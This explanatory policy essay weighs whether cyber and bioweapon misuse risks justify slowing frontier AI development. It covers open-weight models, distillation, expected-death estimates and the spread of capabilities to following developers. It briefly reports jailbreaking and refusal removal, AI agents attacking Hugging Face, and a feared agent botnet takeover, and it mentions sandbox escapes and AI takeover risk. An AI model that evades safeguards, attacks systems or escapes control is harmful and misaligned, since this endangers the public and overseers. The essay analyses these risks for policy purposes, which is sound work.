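In November 2026 the American company Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small trial of its open-weight model Beam. The trial tested whether Beam would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. This is the right comparison for measuring what Beam's release adds. Reflection scored the plans for 14 elements that a successful laboratory procedure would need. However, the trial covered one pathogen, involved no laboratory work and was too small for statistically significant results. The company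 says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

So there is little evidence on the newest downloadable models, although that evidence is starting to matter more. According to the same taxonomy paper, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. By July, CAISI had found that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. If biology follows a similar path, downloadable models have now reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out such help. Failing to rule out a danger is weak evidence that it exists, but the failure matters more when nobody can recall the model.

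Open-weight models may also acquire biological ability indirectly, through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In Anthropic's research, distilling a frontier model passed on dangerous biological and hacking capabilities even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. General reasoning seems to carry over, which could limit the benefit of removing hazardous biology from a model's training data.

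### Biological design tools

*Biological design tools* are specialised AI models trained on genetic or protein data. Scientists write a protein or a stretch of DNA as a string of letters, and a model can learn from millions of natural examples which patterns work, much as a language model learns grammar. It can then predict what a change would do or propose a new sequence with a chosen property. The best-known example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence.

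These tools help researchers develop drugs and vaccines. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists the ability to accurately predict how easily a pathogen spreads and how it causes disease as one concern.

Biological AI tools can be small compared with frontier AI models, and their developers often publish them. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a Californian research non-profit, has 40 billion weights in its largest version. Kimi K3 has 70 times as many. Evo 2 is one of the most capable models of its kind, but a rule that applied only to the most capable general models, or to those that cost the most to train, would not cover it. A release restriction written for chatbots would not cover it either. Either policy would have to name such tools separately to cover them.

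How much this gap matters depends on who the attacker is. Someone copying a known pathogen doesn't need a tool for inventing new ones. Such a tool also produces only a sequence, which somebody still has to make and test. Terrorists have historically preferred technologies that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt over sophisticated innovations, according to an article in CTC Sentinel. Design tools are therefore likely to matter more for states and other groups with trained staff.

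Frontier models could change that by operating the tools for people who don't understand them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a model and a tool together may have abilities that don't show up when evaluators test them separately. Anthropic's venom case gives some idea of how the two fit together, although the researcher was an expert. Claude helped build software that generates new versions of venom molecules, and such software may keep working after Anthropic closes the account.

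Restricting frontier AI could delay better agents for running these tools, even without restricting the tools themselves. The delay would last only until an open-weight agent could run them well enough, and evaluators would have to test open-weight agents with the tools to know when that had happened.

### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that releasing open-weight models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation if the models could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use biological weapons. Greenblatt was very uncertain about this number.

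"In expectation" means on average over many possible futures. In most years nobody would die. The average comes from a small chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people:

expected deaths per year = added yearly chance of a pandemic × deaths in that pandemic

Greenblatt puts the added chance of a pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give an average of 30,000 deaths a year. To reach the headline figure of 100,000, the chance would have to be about 0.33%, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt expects a few extreme events to account for much of the harm, and adds that one widely reported attack could inspire others. The headline figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

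Greenblatt acknowledges that the weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how many people would try. One reader objected that terrorists rarely choose the most damaging plan, even though many simpler destructive plans are available. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk substantially, but thought a few fairly competent attempts would be enough to produce probabilities this small.

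The estimate also compares open release with a world where closed models have good safeguards against biological misuse. If a terrorist could get the same help from a poorly protected closed model, publishing another model's weights would add less risk. Safeguards on some models have improved since then, as the bird flu case shows, but the chikungunya platform found other models that would answer.

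One rough check is to assume that models multiply the yearly chance of a pandemic caused by amateurs by 1.4, the laboratory trial's central estimate for a typical task. For that to add 0.33 percentage points, the chance without AI would have to be about 0.8% a year, or one such pandemic every 125 years. That seems too high, given that no amateur is known to have caused a pandemic. With a multiplier of 2.6, the top of the trial's range, one every 500 years would be enough. Small gains at each stage of a long project could also compound into a larger gain.

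The estimate therefore probably requires more uplift than mid-2025 models provided. Greenblatt was describing models above a threshold that those models may not have reached. He thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, used well, was above the thresholds in companies' safety policies. People in the trial could use o3 and still struggled, which is some evidence that it was not above them. Nobody has published a comparable trial of the models now available to download. The absence of a pandemic won't settle the question either, since an added risk of 0.33% a year would cause no pandemic in more than 99 years out of 100.

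If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the expected damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large. Greenblatt still advised people worried about AI systems seizing control not to campaign against releasing open-weight models. Greenblatt put the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30% and argued that open weights reduce it by letting outside researchers study capable models and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

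The case for release thus depends on a benefit that is even harder to measure than the deaths. Another reader pointed out that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with small ones, which a policy could leave unrestricted. Greenblatt also said that publishing models' weights would probably do more harm than good once the models could greatly speed up AI research or the invention of new biological weapons, or could copy themselves and survive without human help.

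### Predicting the first attack

In the Belfer Center paper, Stephen Casper and colleagues examine how an attack might happen rather than how many people it would kill. They wrote it as a *pre-mortem*, an exercise in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. They look for mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments, and end with two invented scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports that they also suggest steps to prevent an attack and warn that companies must act now.

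A pre-mortem is good for finding weak points that people overlook when they assume all will go well. It is less useful for estimating how likely the failure is, because it starts by supposing that the failure has happened. It also directs attention to mistakes that companies and governments can correct. The number of people who want to start an epidemic may matter just as much, but companies and governments have little control over it.

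Predictions about how an attack will happen can help in choosing between the two policies. Greenblatt's average doesn't help with this, because a pandemic would look much the same whichever model had helped cause it. If the first attackers used a downloaded model with its refusals removed, that would support restricting model releases. If they got past the safeguards on a leading closed model, that would support stronger safeguards or slower frontier development.

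But someone would have to find out which model the attackers had used, and using a private copy leaves few traces. And the first major attack may be a cyberattack, since these are far more common than biological attacks. Even perfect predictions about a cyberattack would reveal little about how someone might use AI to make a pathogen.

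## What is the argument that these risks favour slowing frontier development?

People who cite cyberattacks and engineered pathogens as reasons to slow the frontier rarely spell out every step of their reasoning. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. Dangerous abilities appear first in frontier models.
2. Within months, models that anyone can use without supervision have the same abilities.
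3. Nobody can reliably stop that spread.
4. Defences take longer to build than the abilities take to spread.
5. Slowing the frontier postpones the whole sequence, including the spread.
6. Defenders would use the extra time.

If all six are true, slowing the frontier would reduce the harm from these two kinds of misuse.

### Why the argument needs every premise

If dangerous abilities first appeared elsewhere, such as in small biological design tools, a limit on frontier models would not cover them. If they stayed inside closed models, developers could guard them with monitoring and access checks. If governments could stop the abilities from spreading, they could do that instead of slowing the frontier. If defences were quick to build, the existing lag between frontier and widely available models would give defenders enough time. If trailing developers kept up their own pace, a slowdown would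 mostly help them catch up. And if nobody used the extra time, a slowdown would only delay much the same harm.

All six premises are empirical, although the last two are predictions about how people would respond to a policy that nobody has tried. Concluding that governments should slow frontier development because it would reduce harm also requires a value judgement that the reduction is worth the drawbacks of the slowdown.

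The claim that abilities spread within months has the best support, and people on both sides accept it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites AISI's July estimate of the lag but concludes that the United States should develop safer open-weight models. The claim that dangerous abilities appear first at the frontier is well supported for hacking but less well supported for biology, where an open-weight model had nearly matched the best closed models on one important test by August 2025.

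People disagree about whether anyone can stop the spread. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. On defences, Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which companies developed in under a year, took longer than the measured lags.

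An argument with six necessary premises can be weaker than it sounds. If each premise is 90% likely to be true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 53%. At 80% each, it is about 26%. These figures understate the argument's strength a little, because a premise can be partly true. For instance, if followers slow down half as much as the leaders, the slowdown still gains some time.

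The argument also depends on when defenders start work. Suppose a frontier model gains a dangerous ability in January, an open-weight model matches it in June, and the defence takes 12 months to build. Defenders who start in January finish the following January, so attackers can use the open-weight model for seven months before the defence is ready. If a slowdown delays the two models to July and December, defenders who wait for the frontier model before starting will finish the next July, which still leaves attackers seven months. If defenders start in January anyway, attackers have only one month.

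A slowdown therefore shortens the dangerous period only if people can start building defences before they have seen what a new model can do. They can stockpile masks or replace outdated software in advance, but they can't fix a flaw that only the new model will find.

### Who makes the argument

Few prominent people call for slowing the frontier because of misuse alone, but Mcmurchie (2026) comes fairly close in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*. Mcmurchie argues that developers can't add future safety improvements to copies of old models, so today's best models, or open equivalents, will eventually be trivial to jailbreak (to talk out of their refusals). Some of those models' capabilities, particularly in biology, will be just as deadly in 2035 as they are now. This is a good argument that the spread of these capabilities is irreversible, but it doesn't show that slowing the frontier would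 leave the world better prepared for it.

Amodei's case in the June essay was based largely on misuse. He said Mythos Preview, his main evidence, had shown that frontier models pose very real risks to cybersecurity. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and dangers from AI acting by itself not long after. He proposed regulating AI roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with outsiders required to test models and the government able to block or reverse a release, but he did not ask for a slowdown. He said stronger measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

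Some people who want stricter limits thought this failed to address the main problem. Amadori, who works at the campaign group ControlAI, replied that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment, and to do so globally.

By September, Amodei did want to slow down, though misuse was not the main reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. Amodei worries that this process, called *recursive self-improvement*, could advance AI faster than developers can learn to understand and control it.

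His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents did little damage, but Amodei argues that more capable agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Agents could launch this cyberattack without a criminal's orders or published weights, so refusing to help criminals would not prevent it.

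Amodei also explains why he thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when others first proposed one. He asked then, "what would you do with the extra time?" Models could not yet act coherently in the world, deceive people in significant ways or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the problems that researchers need to solve, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

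That explanation fits research on controlling AI better than it fits defence against misuse. In 2023, hospitals could have bought better air filters and software companies could have fixed old flaws without a dangerous model to study. The misuse argument's weakness in 2023 was instead that there was much less evidence that dangerous abilities were coming.

In the November essay, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on the choices developers and governments make and is not fixed in advance. He says that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them. He calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but he wants development to go slowly enough to steer.

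Amodei's proposed speed limit is aimed at self-improvement. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, he wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. If Amodei is right that safeguards determine how much misuse a model allows, that is a reason to require better safeguards, but it is a reason to slow down only if those safeguards take time to develop. His account also leaves out open-weight models, a criticism that *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* makes of his earlier writing.

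### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter of 28 July 2026, now has 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. Its statement does not mention cyberattacks or pathogens. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development.

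The letter asks only for the means to slow down, although it is often described as a call to do so. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this distinction was important in attracting so many signatures, since people could sign without believing it was time to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to a count Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories on the first day included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. The letter therefore shows substantial concern among people who build these systems, many of them senior, but not the view of the average employee.

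Most of the signatories Mowshowitz quotes worry about losing control of AI, but misuse also comes up. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects that new models every couple of weeks will significantly increase the consequences of both misuse and misalignment. A comment on the letter's website cites results on CyberGym and ExploitGym as evidence that frontier agents without safeguards could enable cyberattacks at scale.

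Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's sandbox escapes to AI replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks this was deliberate and wise. The ambiguity makes the letter hard to use as evidence about misuse, because people could sign it with quite different fears in mind.

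### Can the misuse argument stand alone?

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, danielms (2026) wants to stop frontier development but leave open-weight models alone. danielms argues that the biggest danger is recursive self-improvement leading to an AI that nobody can contain. On this view, current open-weight models are not intelligent enough, and can't work for long enough, to improve themselves in this way. Smaller developers couldn't use them to do it either, because the research needs enormous computing power. The leading companies' internal models are far better at AI research, and their lead is probably growing. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

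If those claims are right, stopping frontier work is urgent whether or not anyone restricts open weights. But the post is about self-improvement, so it gives no reason to worry less about criminals with copies of GLM-5.3.

The table shows how the argument changes when the danger is loss of control instead of misuse.

| Premise | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities appear first at the frontier | Needed | Needed |
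| They spread within months | Needed | Not needed, since a model can cause harm from inside its developer's systems |
| Nobody can reliably stop the spread | Needed | Not needed |
| Defences take longer to build | Needed, for defences across society | Needed, for methods of controlling AI |
| A slowdown postpones the danger | Needed, and followers must slow too | Needed, but at first only for the developers at the frontier |
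| People would use the time | Needed, mostly from people outside AI companies | Needed, mostly from AI developers and safety researchers |

The argument from loss of control is shorter, and the companies that slow down would do much of the necessary work themselves. The argument from misuse depends on thousands of software makers, hospitals and government departments making use of the time gained by the slowdown, and many of them are already slow to install available fixes.

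In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that if companies learn to control closed models, their lead of about six months limits the danger of a takeover by open-weight models, because the closed ones can warn people and help them prepare. That lead offers less protection against an engineered pathogen, because a vaccine may take longer than six months to develop and distribute.

In principle, misuse alone could justify a slowdown, but the current evidence more strongly supports testing, better safeguards and early access for defenders. Amodei drew much the same conclusion in June, when misuse was his leading concern. The acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face later persuaded him to slow down. The misuse argument would be much stronger with good evidence that trailing developers would slow down too and that defenders would use the extra time. Without that evidence, misuse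 mainly supplements the case for slowing down based on loss of control.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan *regulatory capture*, Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to make or apply rules in ways that serve the industry's interests, for example by making it too expensive for smaller rivals to comply. Sacks had raised a similar objection in September, which *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) summarises as saying that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks thinks product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline AI companies. Product liability lets people sue the maker of a product that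 harms them.

Some supporters of regulation are just as suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Karpf points out that Amodei proposed slowing the race when Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse".

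In June, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), proposed a test of whether a company that calls for a slowdown is sincere. If it has the best model, it should prevent itself from using that model for frontier research. Howard himself opposes slowing self-improvement and would rather give more people access to it.

The usual reply to Sacks is that no company can slow down alone without losing customers to its competitors, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both prefer that both slow down. Each still does better by carrying on, because it gains customers if the other slows and avoids losing them if the other doesn't. Both therefore end up in a race that neither wanted. An agreement could solve this, but competitors that agree to limit what they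 develop may break competition law. For this reason, Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination need government support.

Liability is a weak substitute in cases of misuse. A victim has to show which product caused the harm, but an attacker who runs a private copy of a model leaves few traces. No company could pay for the damage of a pandemic either. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but isn't enough alone.

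Anthropic has also accepted some limits without waiting for a law. Its 14-day wait partly meets Howard's test, though the company can use the new model for research after that. These limits do not seem to have worried investors. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the measures.

A company can benefit from a policy that is also right, so its interest doesn't settle whether the premises are true. That interest is a reason to check the company's evidence, as Japan's AI Safety Institute did with GLM-5.3. The charge of self-interest also fits some policies better than others. A rule that slowed only the leading companies would help their rivals catch up, so the leaders would have little commercial reason to lobby for it. A ban on open-weight models would remove competitors, and an agreement among the leaders could protect their position.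 Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He means to reassure readers that pacing is practical, but his critics suspect that he wants to protect that advantage.

### Attackers already have the models they need

The misuse documented so far did not depend on the strongest models, and slowing frontier development now would not remove anyone's access to weaker ones.

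Supporters of a slowdown can reply that today's ordinary models were frontier models not long ago. If developers had moved more slowly in 2024 and 2025, attackers would have had weaker tools in 2026. New abilities can also make a difference. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 could take full control of some programs, while GLM-5.2, released only two months earlier, could not.

The reply is sound, but it implies a more limited benefit from a slowdown. Slowing development might delay attacks that are not yet possible, while criminals would continue to use existing models for ordinary extortion and data theft. If Saxe is right that criminals gain most from a private assistant that is merely competent, much of the damage may come from capabilities that are already widely available.

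### The cost of delay

Slowing AI also delays any benefits it would bring, and Amodei takes this drawback seriously. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

How many lives a slowdown saves or loses depends on what people do with the time. Suppose, for illustration, that medical advances from AI would save 500,000 lives a year, so that a six-month delay would lose 250,000 lives. Greenblatt's estimate for open-weight models and biological weapons was 100,000 expected deaths a year. Postponing that risk by six months would save 50,000 lives, leaving a net loss of 200,000 if defenders didn't use the time. If they used it to halve the risk permanently, they would save another 50,000 lives a year, which would make up for the net loss after four years.

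A delay may do less harm to patients than this example suggests. In the June essay, Amodei warns that without reform, AI will overload the drug approval system. If trials and approvals are what hold up new treatments, a six-month delay in AI may delay cures by less than six months. Doctors and researchers could also keep using existing models and learn to use them better. Mowshowitz expects that if companies moved resources from raw capability to safety, people would make more use of AI.

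Rao (2026) gives a more ambitious reply in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. He argues that careful development gets to the benefits sooner ("Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI"). That could happen if less careful development would lead to a disaster and then a long ban, but nobody knows how likely the disaster or the ban is.

Slowing frontier development could also harm defenders. The programmer antirez argued in July that open models were not yet capable enough to pose that kind of danger. He also argued that restricting access to models with strong hacking skills prevents volunteers who maintain open-source software from finding some bugs, while determined attackers find a way to use such models or train open ones. This is mainly an objection to restricting access, but it also applies to a frontier slowdown if defenders need better models than the ones they have.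 Amodei himself expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI.

### Uncertain forecasts

Some critics think the predicted harms are too speculative to justify limits. In CBS News's *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said, "I think this is becoming a panic". A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would restrict existing systems because of what future ones might do.

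Past predictions give this objection some support. Several people predicted a disaster if a model like Mythos Preview became widely available, and no publicly known attack has yet proved them right. Forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory.

Until this year, Amodei accepted a version of the objection. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons, but not what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Laws written then might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency rules, which would produce the evidence for better laws later. He also cites the *Collingridge dilemma*, which holds that people can control a technology while it is new but don't yet know what it will do, and that by the time they know, it is often hard to control.

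Open-weight models are an extreme case of this dilemma, because nobody can recall the weights after release if a forecast of harm turns out to be right. A slowdown is easier to reverse, although the lost time can't be recovered. This asymmetry justifies acting on weaker evidence than usual, but the evidence must still meet some standard, because otherwise the same reasoning could justify blocking almost every new technology.

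A more modest response to uncertainty is to prepare. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy under which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will unfold. The strategy includes tools for seeing what frontier systems can do and for verifying international agreements. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the employees' letter, which contains a very similar request.

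Preparation of this kind requires only a reasonable chance that all six premises will prove true and that building the tools will take longer than governments would have in an emergency. The case for slowing down immediately requires much more, including evidence that a delay at the frontier would also delay the models that attackers can download.

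## Would slowing the frontier also slow the models that follow?

Slowing the frontier would probably slow the models that follow, but by less. The few published estimates imply that if only American companies held back, about half of the delay would reach Chinese developers, who publish the leading open-weight models. The size of that share matters because if followers weren't delayed too, attackers would get capable models as soon as they otherwise would, and defenders would have less time.

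### The arithmetic of a delay

Suppose that without any new policy, a frontier model would gain some dangerous ability today and an open-weight model would match it L months later. A frontier restriction then delays the frontier model by d months. The *pass-through*, p, is the share of that delay that also delays the open-weight model. It is 0 if followers keep to their own schedule and 1 if they slip by as much as the leaders. Counting in months from today:

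open-weight model arrives = L + p × d

The frontier model arrives in month d. The defenders' *head start* is the period in which they can use the ability before attackers have unsupervised access to it:

head start = L + p × d − d = L − (1 − p) × d

The table uses a lag of six months, which is within the range that testers measured in 2026, and a policy that lasts three.

| Policy | Frontier model arrives | Open-weight model arrives | Head start |
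|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| Frontier delay, p = 1 | Month 3 | Month 9 | 6 months |
| Frontier delay, p = 0.5 | Month 3 | Month 7.5 | 4.5 months |
| Frontier delay, p = 0 | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months |
| Release restriction | Month 0 | Month 9 | 9 months |

If followers don't slow at all, attackers still get the ability in month 6, but defenders get it three months late, which halves their head start. If followers slow as much as the leaders, attackers also get the ability three months late, and the head start stays the same. A frontier delay lengthens the head start only if followers slow down more than the leaders.

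A release restriction of r months delays the weights but not the frontier, so the arrival date and the head start both become L + r, assuming that every developer able to publish such a model complies. The two policies can also offset each other's weaknesses. With a pass-through of one half, the three-month frontier delay shortens defenders' head start by 1.5 months, and a 1.5-month release restriction would restore it.

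Whether the arrival date or the head start matters more depends on the defence. A later arrival gives people more time for work they can start in advance, such as stockpiling masks. But if they need the new model to find flaws, only a longer head start gives them more time to fix those flaws.

The model treats each ability as appearing on a single day, and it uses one lag for everything, although the lag in biology may be close to zero. It assumes that defenders get the frontier model as soon as it exists, and it doesn't cover abilities that published models already have. The pass-through is also unlikely to be constant, since followers can learn from older frontier models for a while but would eventually run short of things to copy. If the delay is long enough, the leaders lose their lead. With L = 6, p = 0 and d = 9, the head start is minus three months, so the open-weight model gains the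 ability first.

### Why copying ties followers to leaders

Distilling a strong model means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. This is cheaper than independent development because the strong model's developer has already done the trial and error. In its July statement on open weights, Anthropic argues that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their supply of chips would ordinarily allow, bringing them within a few months of American companies but not level with them.

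If followers depend on copying frontier models, most of any delay at the frontier should also delay them, because nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist yet. AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil, and worse algorithms and weights to steal.

The newsletter essay *America First* takes the idea furthest. It asks whether the United States could slow AI progress worldwide by itself, without a treaty, if Chinese progress follows American progress. The essay admits that this is speculation with little empirical grounding, and proposes measuring what proportion of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. That would be a very useful and nearly direct measurement of the pass-through.

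Followers can distil only from models they can query. A company could therefore slow them by keeping a new model private while continuing to develop it. This would protect the company's lead, but it would also keep the model from defenders, unless the company gave them special access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It also would not reduce the risk of accidents inside the company.

Amodei wants to slow the frontier and crack down on distillation, but the crackdown would make the slowdown less effective at delaying followers. Suppose the crackdown doubled the lag to 12 months but left followers entirely on their own schedule, so that p fell to 0. A three-month frontier delay would then no longer postpone the open-weight model. Even so, that model would arrive in month 12, and defenders would have a nine-month head start. Both are better than anything a frontier delay achieves in the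 table. Stopping distillation might therefore help defenders more than slowing the frontier, if it is possible.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

People disagree bitterly about how much followers copy from frontier models. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of using large-scale covert distillation to extract capabilities from Claude Fable 5, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called Moonshot's alleged conduct "a heist". *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into Kimi K3.

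Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that Moonshot AI employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Several outside experts called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

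Xian's reply is good evidence that Moonshot didn't build K3 from scratch on Fable's answers. It is weaker evidence that Moonshot didn't use Fable in post-training, which can be much shorter than the main training run, and Moonshot didn't publish the weights until 27 July. The date may also understate how long Moonshot had access to Fable. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) says that Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July. If Fable 5 was one of the two, Moonshot could have used it before the withdrawal.

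Whether or not distillation counts as theft, the pass-through depends on how much worse K3 would have been without American models to learn from. Outsiders can't work that out without Anthropic's usage records and Moonshot's training data. *America First* is confident that K3 borrowed something but doubts that borrowing explains everything K3 can do, and concedes that its own evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets".

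Alibaba and Z.ai face similar allegations. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, mentions claims that Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 both learned from Claude Opus 4.6. Lebovic tests an implication of these claims without trying to establish whether they are true. A White House memorandum of 23 April had said that distilled models appear to match the original on selected benchmarks but don't match its full performance.

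Lebovic's team used ten hacking scenarios based on flaws it had found itself and never made public, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. A model passed only if it found the flaw and exploited it without help. Both Chinese models did better than Opus 4.6. In some scenarios, a small Qwen model that can run on a laptop in compressed form also beat Opus 4.6. The previous generation of small Qwen models couldn't complete the evaluation. Two newer closed models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still beat GLM-5.1.

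Whether or not the allegations are true, the result suggests that followers can make progress of their own, so the pass-through for hacking is below 1. Either the Chinese developers got there by themselves, or a model can overtake the one it was trained to imitate, at least at hacking. But the result comes from only ten scenarios, and in a larger assessment in July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5.1, was only about level with Opus 4.6.

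### Chips, and what followers develop for themselves

How fast followers could advance on their own depends heavily on chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts total US AI computing power at about nine times China's.

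China's own chip industry can't easily close that gap. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing tiny circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML has made. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC works without these machines, so it gets fewer usable chips from each wafer, and the chips perform worse. The article, which predates most of 2026, predicted that SMIC would remain behind through 2027 and 2028 and that Chinese developers would keep relying partly on smuggling.

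Mowshowitz notes that Amodei's November essay backs three chip-control bills in Congress. Unlike a crackdown on distillation, chip controls should increase both the lag and the pass-through. Followers would have less computing power to replace what they could no longer copy, so a slowdown at the frontier would delay them more. But the controls affect only future training. A criminal outside China could still use American chips to run a model that a Chinese company has already published.

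Followers can also do more with fewer chips than the ratio suggests. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with perhaps a tenth of the computation. *America First* credits Chinese labs with inventing several techniques that American labs now use in the basic design of their models, and some of the experts Shen cites point to innovations in Kimi K3.

Followers may be able to develop hacking skills with particularly little copying from frontier models. A program can check automatically whether an attack worked, so a model can improve through practice, without a stronger model to imitate. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 this way. Biology offers fewer automatic checks, because someone has to do the experiment. This is a reason to expect that slowing the frontier would slow followers less in hacking than in pathogen design, but nobody has measured either effect.

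### How large is the pass-through?

The best available estimate comes from AI Futures Project, which put the American lead in August at about four to eight months. It estimated that if American companies stopped completely, Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up. That is roughly twice the lead, because they would no longer benefit from American progress.

When followers catch up, the head start is zero, so L = (1 − p) × d, where L is the lead, p is the pass-through and d is the length of the halt. With a lead of six months and a halt of 12, p is 0.5. A lead of four months would make it 0.67, and a lead of eight months 0.33.

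Parrack's figures give a similar answer by a different method. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Extra computing power doesn't speed up research in proportion, so Parrack guesses that the American lab's research is about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. If Chinese developers had nobody to copy and moved at 1/1.9 of the frontier's usual speed, any delay at the frontier would set them back by about 47% of its length.

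The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Both start from informed guesses by people who favour slowing down or analyse how to do it, and neither is specific to hacking or biology. Both are also estimates for Chinese developers in general, but attackers need only one good open-weight model, from any country. A frontier restriction might not cover an American company that publishes models somewhat below the frontier. Still, a value near the middle is much more plausible than either extreme.

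### Six weeks that became three days

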